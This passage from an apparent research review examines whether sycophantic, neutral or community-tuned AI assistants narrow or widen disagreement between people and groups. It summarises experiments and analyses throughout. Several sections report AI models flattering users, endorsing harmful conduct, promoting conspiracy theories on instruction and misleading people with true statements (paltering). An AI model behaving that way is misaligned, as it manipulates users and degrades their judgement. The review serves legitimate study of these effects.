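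An assistant might also affect how its user treats the people on the other side of a disagreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than the advisers did. If human advisers sided with 40 users in 100, for example, a model would side with about 60. Even when users described deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful conduct, the models endorsed it 47 per cent of the time, according to Stanford University (2026).

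The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read an AI's advice about an imagined dispute, and others chatted with an AI about a real conflict from their own lives. After one interaction with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. One likely reason, according to Iyer's description of an earlier version of the work, is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

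Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI worked as a safeguard. The Decoder reports that neither significantly changed people's judgement of their own fault or their willingness to make up. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more, and PsyPost reports that people often described them as fair and honest.

These were quarrels between individuals, not conflicts between social groups. If the neighbours fell out over a campaign sign on their shared fence, the findings suggest that a sycophantic assistant would make each less likely to apologize, but they don't show that it would make the club member think worse of campaigners in general. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the experiments compared the sycophantic AI with one designed not to flatter, so the results can't show whether people would have been more willing to make peace without any AI.

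### Flattering advice that narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included a group that made its decisions without AI. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each 10 decisions from a set of 30. All 30 came from an earlier study by other researchers, which made it harder for them to pick cases that would produce a particular result. The decisions included how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest savings, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation.

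For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version of the chatbot had instructions written to imitate an ordinary consumer product. The other was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The opening message stated the participant's leaning unless they edited it out.

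The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 standard deviations that separated those who had no chat. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, with no clear difference between moral questions and the rest. The only task with even weak evidence of divergence was deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Of 249 researchers who had read a description of the experiment, 82 per cent predicted that the advice would push people apart.

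The gap narrowed less when the assistant was more flattering. In the second version, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but not enough to outweigh whatever else in the conversations drew them together.

The convergence doesn't seem to be just a result of careless answers. Carelessness would shrink the gap by moving extreme choices towards the middle, but it can't explain why participants made smaller errors after the ordinary chat in tasks with a correct answer. The size of the effect is less certain, because three of the tasks allowed only two choices. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead measured participants' confidence in one of the options for those three tasks, the overall effect fell from 0.21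 to 0.13 standard deviations.

Hearing arguments from both sides is not enough to explain the convergence. If the neighbours each heard three arguments for their own side and two against, and weighed them equally, they would still move apart, to about 69 and 31 per cent. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people gave opposing arguments extra weight. They suggest instead that users expect flattery and correct for it, but still learn from the information that comes with it.

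In a simple form of their model, the two users start at +1 and −1 on some scale, and the assistant's honest estimate is 0. The assistant shifts each message towards the user's side. Each user subtracts the shift they expect, then moves a quarter of the way towards the result. If the flattery is as strong as expected, both users correct the message back to 0 and move to +0.75 and −0.75, so the gap falls from 2 to 1.5. If the flattery exceeds expectations by 1, the corrected messages match the users' starting positions and neither user moves. If it exceeds them by 2, the users end at +1.25 and −1.25. In general, the users move apart only when the unexpected part of the flattery is larger than half the distance between them.

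Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others, as one would expect if people learn from experience to discount flattery. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the discounting was inferred from participants' choices, not observed directly.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main comparisons. "Ordinary" means that the chatbot had no instruction to flatter or validate.

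| Study | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths, number puzzle | Ordinary | Random examples | Fewer correct answers, more confidence |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No clear change in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | Told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Cheng and colleagues, personal disputes | Sycophantic | Non-sycophantic AI | More sure of being right, less willing to repair |
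| Conlon and Schwardmann, 30 decisions | Ordinary | No chat | Opposite leanings 0.22 s.d. closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, 30 decisions | Told to reinforce the leaning | No chat | No clear change |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once chatbots instructed to be sycophantic are separated from ordinary ones. Ordinary chatbots did not make political attitudes clearly more extreme, and they narrowed disagreement over the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied. The number-puzzle study is a partial exception, but it measured confidence and accuracy, not the distance between people who disagreed. Its participants also had no source of evidence apart from the chatbot, and an ordinary chatbot could inform them about the rule only through the sequences it selected.

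A sentence or two of standing instructions could make the shooting club's assistant far more one-sided than any commercial default. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the version they had told to reinforce that leaning.

The instructed chatbots still had different effects in the two sets of experiments, and the topic may explain why. Few people have a firm view on how to allocate a budget between two imaginary goods, so even a flattering answer can teach them something. On gun control, people may care more about staying loyal to their side. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to identity, but their policy question had no party labels, so it did not test this. On the other hand, people already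 know many of the arguments about gun control, which should make them harder to persuade. An experiment that used the same instructions for both kinds of topic could show whether the topic explains the difference.

There is better evidence that content matters more than tone. Rathje and colleagues found a difference in extremity only when the chatbots supplied facts. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people converged, followed by agreement and then flattery. An assistant that praises the club member may therefore do little harm to the member's judgement if it includes the campaigners' best evidence, and could do less harm than a neutral-sounding assistant that leaves this evidence out.

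It remains unclear whether users allow for a chatbot's slant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that they can. In that experiment, people led to see a chatbot as politically biased rated it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations in the stronger of two conditions. But Rathje and colleagues' participants saw bias mainly in chatbots that disagreed with them. Users who distrust unwelcome answers and accept welcome ones are making the wrong adjustment, because an unwelcome fact from a flattering source deserves extra weight.

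### From one user to a community

None of these experiments tracked political attitudes over months of use. The longest relevant study lasted three weeks and concerned close relationships. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support but changed how they approached the people closest to them. People who find friends more tiring than an assistant may hear fewer objections from them, including political ones, but the study did not test that.

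*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports the experiment closest to a community-tuned assistant, using chatbots that spoke for a political party. Each participant chose an issue and exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot. Participants whose own party's chatbot agreed with them ended with affective polarization 3.1 points higher than those whose own party's chatbot disagreed, and 5.3 points higher than those who talked to an opposing party's chatbot that agreed with them. These groups did not differ in how extreme their own positions were, perhaps because participants had chosen issues they already cared about.

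Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether a chatbot that agrees with its user increases hostility compared with no conversation. The differences in affective polarization had disappeared when most of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later. This suggests that the effect of a single conversation may not last, but a club member might consult the club's assistant every week.

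Unlike an assistant that flatters an individual, one tuned to a community can argue for the community's view whatever the member thinks. Suppose the club and the campaign each have one member who gives the claim about permit laws a 60 per cent chance of being true and one who gives it 40. If each member's assistant offers three arguments for that member's own opinion, the first member in each group moves to 84 per cent and the second to 16. The members of each group are now far apart, but both groups still average 50 per cent, so the distance between the groups remains zero.

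If the assistants instead affirm each community's view, both campaigners hear three arguments for the claim and end at 84 and 69 per cent. Both club members hear three against it and end at 31 and 16. The members of each group now agree more closely, and the groups' averages are about 53 points apart. Most real communities already lean one way, so the two kinds of assistant would give a typical member similar answers. They would give a dissenter opposite answers. The experiments on sycophancy matched the assistant to each individual's opinion, so they did not measure how a dissenter's views change when the assistant affirms the group's view.

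## What untuned assistants do, and the case for tuning them

When a community tunes its assistant, its members miss the answers an untuned assistant would have given them. If those answers bring people closer together, members lose that benefit even when the tuned assistant changes nobody's mind. The loss may be very small if many members would never have used an untuned assistant.

### The Financial Times analysis

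On 28 March 2026, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued in the Financial Times that chatbots moderate political opinion while social media polarizes it. He borrowed part of the argument from the writer Dan Williams. Williams holds that social media shifted influence from experts to the public and that language models shift it back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

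Burn-Murdoch's data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. The survey gave him tens of thousands of answers about policy and about social and political beliefs. He then had language models play users and discuss politics with the leading chatbots. According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), half of the simulated users received beliefs taken from the survey and half did not. Burn-Murdoch estimated each user's final position as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 per cent) and the chatbot's reply (20 per cent).

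In the passages reproduced in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, every chatbot pulled users away from the extremes. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts, and Grok pulled them towards the centre-right. On average, this held even when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

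The analysis measured chatbots' replies. No humans took part in the conversations, so it did not test whether anyone changed their mind. The averaging rule produced all the movement in opinion, and it makes convergence very likely. Suppose the club member is at 2 on the 0-to-10 scale of support for permits, the campaigner is at 9, and the assistant's replies to both amount to a 6. Averaging moves them to 2.8 and 8.4, so the gap falls from 7 to 5.6. If the assistant flatters each of them by moving its reply halfway towards their position, they end at 2.4 and 8.7, and the gap still falls, to 6.3. An assistant that agreed completely with both would leave the gap at 7.

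Under this averaging rule, the gap grows only if the replies are further apart than the users already are. But people often become more extreme when they hear new arguments for what they already believe, as they did in the like-minded discussion groups and in Rathje and colleagues' experiments with validating chatbots. Averaging can't reproduce that effect, the one that matters most for community-tuned assistants.

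Burn-Murdoch justified the 20 per cent weight with a study of AI persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025. It had nearly 77,000 participants and covered 19 models and 707 political issues, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. But Rosen-Birch objects that the study tested models told to persuade people and does not support a general 20 per cent shift towards whatever a chatbot says by default. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) adds that the most persuasive arguments in the study tended to be the least accurate, which seems at odds with the idea that chatbots persuade people to adopt expert views.

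Rosen-Birch's claim that the analysis ignored sycophancy is weaker. Burn-Murdoch wrote that he had accounted for it, and for Democrats and Republicans using different chatbots. He showed that the replies remained less extreme than hardline users despite some flattery. How real partisans respond to such replies is a separate question.

Brady and Finkel, two professors at Northwestern University, accept in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that chatbots can moderate people's views, but point out that the best evidence comes from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge their users. They expect commercial products to polarize people instead, because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in early 2026 and advertising rewards whatever keeps people coming back. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, expects the opposite, since developers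 build mainly for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers. Both are predictions about future products, and Burn-Murdoch's results describe only the chatbots he tested in March 2026.

### Where the centre is

A finding that chatbots pull people towards the centre also depends on where the researcher places the centre. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, recounts an exchange with Burn-Murdoch about his scale. According to the blogger, the survey used questions that separate Democrats from Republicans especially well, and the far-left end of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of the people the chatbots moved away from an extreme were ordinary Democrats. People at the end of any scale can also move only inwards, so any reply short of full agreement counts as moderation.

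"Moderate" and "expert-aligned" can also mean different things. On whether vaccines cause autism, the expert answer is at one end of the scale, and a halfway position would be wrong. Researchers can estimate how many suicides a gun permit law prevents, but they can't say how much inconvenience to gun owners that is worth. An assistant that seems moderate on permits has therefore made a choice that the research doesn't settle.

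Existing law may influence that choice. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70 per cent of the time, but backed the same trade-off only about 34 per cent of the time when the question presented it as new. If this applies to gun laws, the same assistant might defend permits in a state that has them and advise against them in a state that doesn't. From Arse to Elbow similarly complains that some opinions now on the fringe may turn out to be right, and that marginalizing them does not make a technology neutral.

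The problem is greater outside the United States. Universal public health coverage is a left-wing proposal in American politics but a settled institution in Britain, so a reply that would make an American more moderate could look radical to a British reader. On Catalan independence, an assistant can't even identify a middle position without deciding whether to count voters in Catalonia or in all of Spain.

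### Experiments in which AI narrowed differences

Experiments with real people avoid the averaging problem. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two, involving 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot either about their theory, which the chatbot was told to talk them out of, or about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Fact-checkers found that 99 per cent of a sample of the chatbot's claims were true.

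To try to find out why it worked, the same researchers ran two new experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). As before, participants described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked to the AI and rated their belief again. This time the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

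| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original version | 10.9 points |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
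| Second | Original version | 14.6 |
| Second | One message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still matter somewhat. Belief also fell among the participants whose friends and family most often shared the theory, by 7.3 points more than among similar people who had talked about something else. An assistant may therefore be able to weaken a belief even when a community shares it.

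These results answer part of Brady and Finkel's objection. The AI worked about as well when it informed people as when it tried to persuade them. But it was still instructed to supply facts and counterarguments, which an everyday assistant would have to do unprompted. Hagar found that Claude Opus 5.5 cited more conspiratorial articles when its memory described a distrustful user, which suggests that some assistants become less likely to supply facts and counterarguments to the people who need them most.

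The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when told to argue against it. Participants also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

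Adding an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points but left the fall at 11.0. Some of the remaining rise came from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Newer models differed widely, even though all had permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. An assistant's moderating effect thus depends heavily on its instructions, and the shooting club can quickly write its own.

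Correcting a false belief brings groups closer only if one group holds it more than the other. Some experiments have addressed political disagreement directly. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, 811 people discussed American support for Ukraine with a chatbot that either argued for a more moderate position or confirmed their existing view. The moderating chatbot reduced ideological polarization by about 20 percentage points compared with the confirming one, and the effect persisted a month later. Most measures of affective polarization hardly changed. Part of the 20-point difference may come from the confirming chatbot pushing people apart.

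Feelings towards people on the other side may depend more on how a chatbot talks to users. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked to chatbots that argued against their most polarized views. Their positions became more moderate overall, and chatbots that listened attentively and acknowledged the user's points also improved feelings towards the other side.

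In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that helps groups write a statement their members can accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members first write down their opinions. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system produces a revised one in the same way.

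The voting rule can find common ground, but it can also produce a majority's statement. Suppose five neighbours are choosing between statements favouring no permits, quick permits or strict permits. Two club members rank them in that order, two campaigners rank them in the reverse order, and the fifth neighbour puts quick permits first. Quick permits beat each alternative by three votes to two, though only one person likes them best. If the fifth neighbour joined the club and adopted its ranking, the no-permits statement would win instead.

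*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided after the process than before. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. When the researchers repeated the study with a demographically representative British sample, positions again converged on some topics.

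There are objections to drawing broader conclusions from this. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think discussion should aim at agreement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The Habermas Machine also receives everyone's opinions before it writes anything, whereas each neighbour's private assistant gets no input from the other neighbour.

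These studies show that AI can narrow differences when researchers give it that task. Conlon and Schwardmann's study is still the closest test of ordinary advice. In it, a sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together, but most of the decisions had little to do with party politics.

### How Americans see the default answers

An assistant can't moderate the views of people who refuse to use it, and many Americans think the default answers favour one side. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models about 30 political topics and had people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic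 views.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties perceived a left-leaning slant in almost every model's answers. They perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. One answer rated as left-leaning, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued for abolishing the death penalty because an execution leaves no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A supporter of the death penalty could feel that such an answer was written for somebody else, even if everything in it was true.

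The slant people perceive does not always match what other methods find. Burn-Murdoch's analysis found that Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, whereas Americans in Westwood and colleagues' study ranked models from xAI, Grok's maker, as the second most left-leaning. A Washington Post test in 2026 found that Grok leaned left more often than not, as did Arya, a chatbot that Gab markets as conservative, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of cases in the same test. The studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok, and Burn-Murdoch measured slant against survey positions, which are not the standard a reader applies to a single answer.

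Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The answers then expressed more ambivalence, people saw them as less slanted, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models. This is weak evidence that perceived slant keeps people from using them, because the increase was small and people who express interest in a survey may not go on to use the product.

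The result also weakens the case for tuning, because a single instruction made the answers more acceptable without giving each party its own assistant. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture*, published by Free Systems, reports that in a later round in summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above answers that favoured their own side. But participants in Rathje and colleagues' study rated chatbots as unbiased when the chatbots validated them. People who say they want neutral answers may partly mean answers that agree with them without sounding partisan.

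### The pluralist argument

Some people conclude instead from the perceived slant that assistants should have openly different values. Any default answer to a question about values expresses some set of norms. Even neutrality tends to favour existing arrangements, as Hall acknowledges. When a few companies supply the default for hundreds of millions of people, they apply their norms to communities that never agreed to them. Hall says in Harrison's article that separate models for different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to be dictating values to everyone.

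One can argue for tuning on the grounds that a religious minority is entitled to an assistant that takes its beliefs seriously, even if its members drift slightly further from everyone else as a result. This argument doesn't require tuned assistants to improve relations between groups. A society might reasonably accept a little more ideological polarization in exchange for giving minorities such assistants.

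Another part of the pluralist argument is that if assistants share one political slant, society may split into people who trust AI and people who don't, as a Manhattan Institute report warns. The second group would then lose whatever correction the default answers offer. But the same report warns that politically diverse assistants could also deepen polarization, since people might seek out the ones that reinforce their beliefs.

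The first danger shows some sign of occurring in who volunteers to be corrected. When Costello and colleagues' debunking chatbot became available to the public, its users differed greatly from the original sample. *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) reports that the most common political identity among those who completed its survey was "strong Democrat", and that more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Experiments pay people to talk to an assistant that disagrees with them, but the people who choose to do so outside an experiment may be those who need it least.

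Whether tuning would help then depends on how many more people it attracts and how it changes their views. Suppose that 30 per cent of the shooting club would use an untuned assistant, and that it would move each of them half a point towards the campaign's view of permits. The club's average would move by 0.15 points. A lightly tuned assistant that moved each user only 0.4 points, but attracted 60 per cent of the club, would move the average further, by 0.24 points. One that 90 per cent used, and that moved each of them 0.2 points away from the campaign's view, would move the average 0.18 points in the wrong direction. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why popularity alone can't justify a tuned assistant.

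An assistant that presents several viewpoints by default might attract sceptics without any tuning. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* describes a study in which a news chatbot that did this appealed even to people who distrust mainstream media. The researchers worry that their chatbot, which put mainstream and alternative views of climate change side by side, could make a fringe opinion look as well supported as the scientific consensus.

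### What a community might want to tune

Much of what communities want from an assistant has nothing to do with their rivals. A Muslim nurse who asks how to fit night shifts around Ramadan needs an assistant that treats the fast as a fixed commitment and accounts for when it ends each day. A Deaf user may want one that can identify local services that provide sign-language interpreters. People have good reason to leave an untuned assistant that handles such requests badly, and fixing this doesn't involve telling them anything about other groups.

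Adapting an assistant's vocabulary and manner also looks fairly safe. In *Just the Facts*, shorter replies and a different framing did not clearly weaken the effect of the evidence. A familiar manner could even strengthen it slightly by raising trust. Across three experiments, each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further drop of about 2 points in conspiracy belief, although people who trusted AI little changed their minds as well. The experiments did not assign levels of trust, so this does not prove that making an assistant more trusted would make it more persuasive. The experiment with party chatbots is also encouraging, because polarization fell when a chatbot that spoke for the user's own party disagreed with the user. A club member might accept a correction from the club's assistant that they would take as hostile from another assistant.

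But language and customs can be tied to opinions. Google's chatbot refused far more questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian than in English, so users who only wanted answers in their own language also got less information. Customs can involve another group directly. Many Protestants in Northern Ireland celebrate the Twelfth of July with parades commemorating a Protestant king's victory over a Catholic one in 1690. An assistant can tell a Protestant user when a parade starts without affecting anyone's opinion of Catholics, but if the user's child asks what the parade is about, the answer may well affect the child's opinion of them.

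Tuning how an assistant describes rival groups is the most direct way to increase hostility. Requiring accuracy would help but would not be enough, given how much GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue accurately. Hall suggests a stricter standard for contested questions, the "Ideological Turing Test", which someone passes by stating an opposing view so well that its supporters would think the speaker was one of them. The club could apply it by showing campaigners its assistant's summary of the case for permits and asking whether they recognize their own reasons.

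An assistant can know a congregation's prayers and festivals and still describe other faiths fairly. But some communities' values are hard to separate from their view of a rival. The shooting club exists partly to oppose what the campaign wants, so an assistant tuned to the club's values will almost inevitably oppose the campaign's. It can still explain, when a member asks, that the campaigners are mostly worried about suicides.

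## How assistant-written messages change relations between groups

An assistant can drive groups apart without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose the two neighbours belong to their street's group chat, and each lets an assistant draft their messages about handgun permits. The drafts may be sharper or gentler than what the neighbours would have typed, and the neighbours will probably send more messages because sending a finished draft takes one tap. If the campaigner tires of the exchange and moves to a chat with other campaigners, the two stop discussing permits in the street's chat, though neither has changed their mind. Each then hears mostly from people who agree with them, and human discussion groups tend to become more extreme in that setting.

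### An experiment with free movement between groups

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, observed this process directly. They recruited 557 people in the United States for 60 online sessions of 6 to 15 people each. Participants first rated their agreement with statements on seven contested topics, such as immigration and gun control. For each session, the researchers picked the topic on which opinions were most evenly spread, then divided participants into chat groups of three or four. The groups talked for four three-minute rounds. After each round, anyone could stay, join another group or start a new one.

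In a third of the sessions, chosen at random, participants wrote without help. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a short message whenever someone in the group posted, and participants could send it, edit it or ignore it. Individual suggestions were based only on the participant's own stance, which the model was told to reinforce "even if it is divisive". Relational suggestions were also based on the other group members' stances, and the model had to acknowledge their points or look for common ground while staying consistent with the participant's view. For someone who opposed stricter immigration rules, an individual suggestion dismissed "fear-driven narratives", while a relational one agreed that children's safety was key and added that migrants could also enrich the community.

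The main outcome was stance assortativity, a score from −1 to 1 that measures how similar opinions are among people in the same discussion group. At 1, people talk only to those who hold the same view. At 0, knowing someone's opinion doesn't help predict the opinions of the people they talk to. The table shows the estimated change in this score per round, with an asterisk marking a statistically significant difference from the sessions without assistance.

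| Change per round | No assistance | Individual suggestions | Relational suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance assortativity | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04* |
| Distance in opinion between groups | +0.11 | +0.29* | +0.05 |
| Distance in opinion within groups | −0.03 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Conversation partners per person | +0.36 | +0.54* | +0.33 |

With relational suggestions, assortativity fell by 0.135 from its first-round level, while without assistance it rose slightly. With individual suggestions, assortativity was largely unchanged, which matches the description of segregation in the paper's abstract, but the distance between groups grew more than two and a half times as fast as without assistance.

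Both results can be true at once. Suppose eight people, four for permits (+1) and four against (−1), start in two groups of four, each with a majority of three to one. The groups' averages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the distance between them is 1, and assortativity is 0. One supporter and one opponent then leave the mostly opposed group and join the other. The larger group now has four supporters and two opponents, and the smaller one has two opponents. The averages are +0.33 and −1, so the distance has grown to 1.33, but assortativity has fallen to −0.07 because most people are now in a large mixed group. People also have four conversation partners on average, up from three. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, where individual suggestions also increased the number of partners.

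Individual suggestions reasonably approximate an assistant with standing instructions to argue its community's case. They are more one-sided than ordinary writing help, so the experiment doesn't show what a plain drafting tool would do. Chance may also have contributed to the wider distance. Five of the 20 sessions with individual suggestions discussed LGBT messaging in schools, compared with one session in each of the other two conditions, though the overall mix of topics did not differ significantly.

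### Sorting rather than persuasion

Only 6.4 per cent of participants changed their stance at any point, so the groups changed mainly because people moved between them. About a third of participants moved after each round. Neither kind of suggestion changed how often people moved, but where they went differed.

Huq and colleagues attribute the difference to how much people wrote and in what tone. AI suggestions made up 45 per cent of messages in the individual condition and 37 per cent in the relational one, and participants sent nearly all of these suggestions unedited. Individual suggestions raised the number of messages by up to 38 per cent, and relational ones by up to 20 per cent. Relational suggestions had the larger effect on tone, making messages 0.136 more positive on an automated scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). With them, even the messages people wrote themselves became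 slightly warmer.

Without assistance, people's messages became less positive the further their views were from those of the rest of their group. With relational suggestions, this decline almost disappeared. This may help keep opponents in the same conversation, since people don't necessarily enjoy the conversations that reduce polarization. In the party-chatbot experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, although measures of deliberation quality stayed the same or improved.

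The researchers' statistical model suggests that the effect of extra messages depended on their tone. When the tone was neutral, each extra message in a group predicted a narrower range of opinion in the next round. Extra messages predicted a wider range only when the average tone was above about 0.31. Groups without assistance averaged between 0.1 and 0.2, so more messages predicted more sorting by opinion. Groups with relational suggestions averaged close to 0.3, where an extra message made almost no difference. Relational suggestions may therefore have worked mainly by stopping conversation from driving opponents away.

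One result from the same model doesn't fit this explanation well. A more positive tone predicted a wider range of opinion only in groups that exchanged more than about 30 messages in a round, but the average was between 12 and 21, depending on the condition and the round. In groups with fewer messages, a more positive tone predicted a narrower range. A separate analysis of whole sessions supports the explanation better, because neither kind of suggestion had a significant effect on assortativity once it accounted for message volume and tone. But the researchers randomized only the suggestions, so volume and tone may partly reflect other differences between groups, such as how well their members got on.

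A few heavy users can change a conversation for everyone. A quarter of the people offered relational suggestions never used one, and those who relied on them most also tended to send the most messages. How much someone used the suggestions did not predict whether they ended up among more varied opinions. In a street's group chat, a campaigner might find it easier to stay in the conversation because somebody else uses an assistant.

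Advice alone did not have this effect. In May 2026, the researchers ran 20 more sessions with 154 people, who saw a reminder that stayed on screen to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone. Their messages became a little more positive, but assortativity did not fall. This comparison is weaker than the main one because these sessions took place at least eight months later, so participants could not have been randomly assigned to the earlier conditions.

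The participants were strangers who could freely leave a group after three minutes. People can't leave a street, a workplace or a family so easily, and an assistant might affect whether they speak up there rather than where they go. The groups were also chat rooms formed around one issue, so the result may not apply to religious and national communities, which hold together for many other reasons.

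### ChatGPT's arrival on a political forum

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues provide evidence from outside the laboratory in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They analyse 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, a large Reddit forum, from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

The researchers scored political slant using speeches that members of Congress gave in 2021. Phrases that Democrats used more often, such as "gun violence", move a comment's score towards −1, and those that Republicans used more often, such as "voter ID laws", move it towards +1. This method is transparent but crude. If the club member wrote that permits would do nothing about gun violence, the comment would count as more liberal. The highest correlation between the researchers' scores and those of seven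 machine-learning classifiers was only about 0.03.

They then compared the change from autumn to winter in 2022–23 with the change over the same months a year earlier, to allow for seasonal patterns. Relative to that earlier year, comments by liberal-leaning commenters moved 0.0030 in the liberal direction, and comments by conservative-leaning commenters moved 0.0026 in the conservative direction. These shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call them substantial because they would move the median comment on either side into the most partisan 30 per cent of that side, but at least half of all comments score zero, so even a tiny shift would move the median comment past many others.

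Comments also became slightly more civil. The researchers measured hostility by how close a comment's words were in meaning to "hate", and toxicity with a model that predicts what share of readers would call a comment toxic. Hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations and toxicity by less than 0.01.

They explain the combination through echoing. Replies that they classified as AI-assisted moved further towards the slant of the message they answered than other replies, whichever side had written it. An echo makes a liberal's reply more liberal when it answers a liberal and more moderate when it answers a conservative. The researchers found that the first effect was stronger, so ideological distance increased overall. Politeness could increase in both cases, since a reply that affirms the previous speaker is unlikely to insult them.

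### Other explanations for the Reddit results

The gap between liberal and conservative authors did not grow after ChatGPT's release. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how far each side's average slant had moved since autumn 2021. Positive numbers mean a conservative shift.

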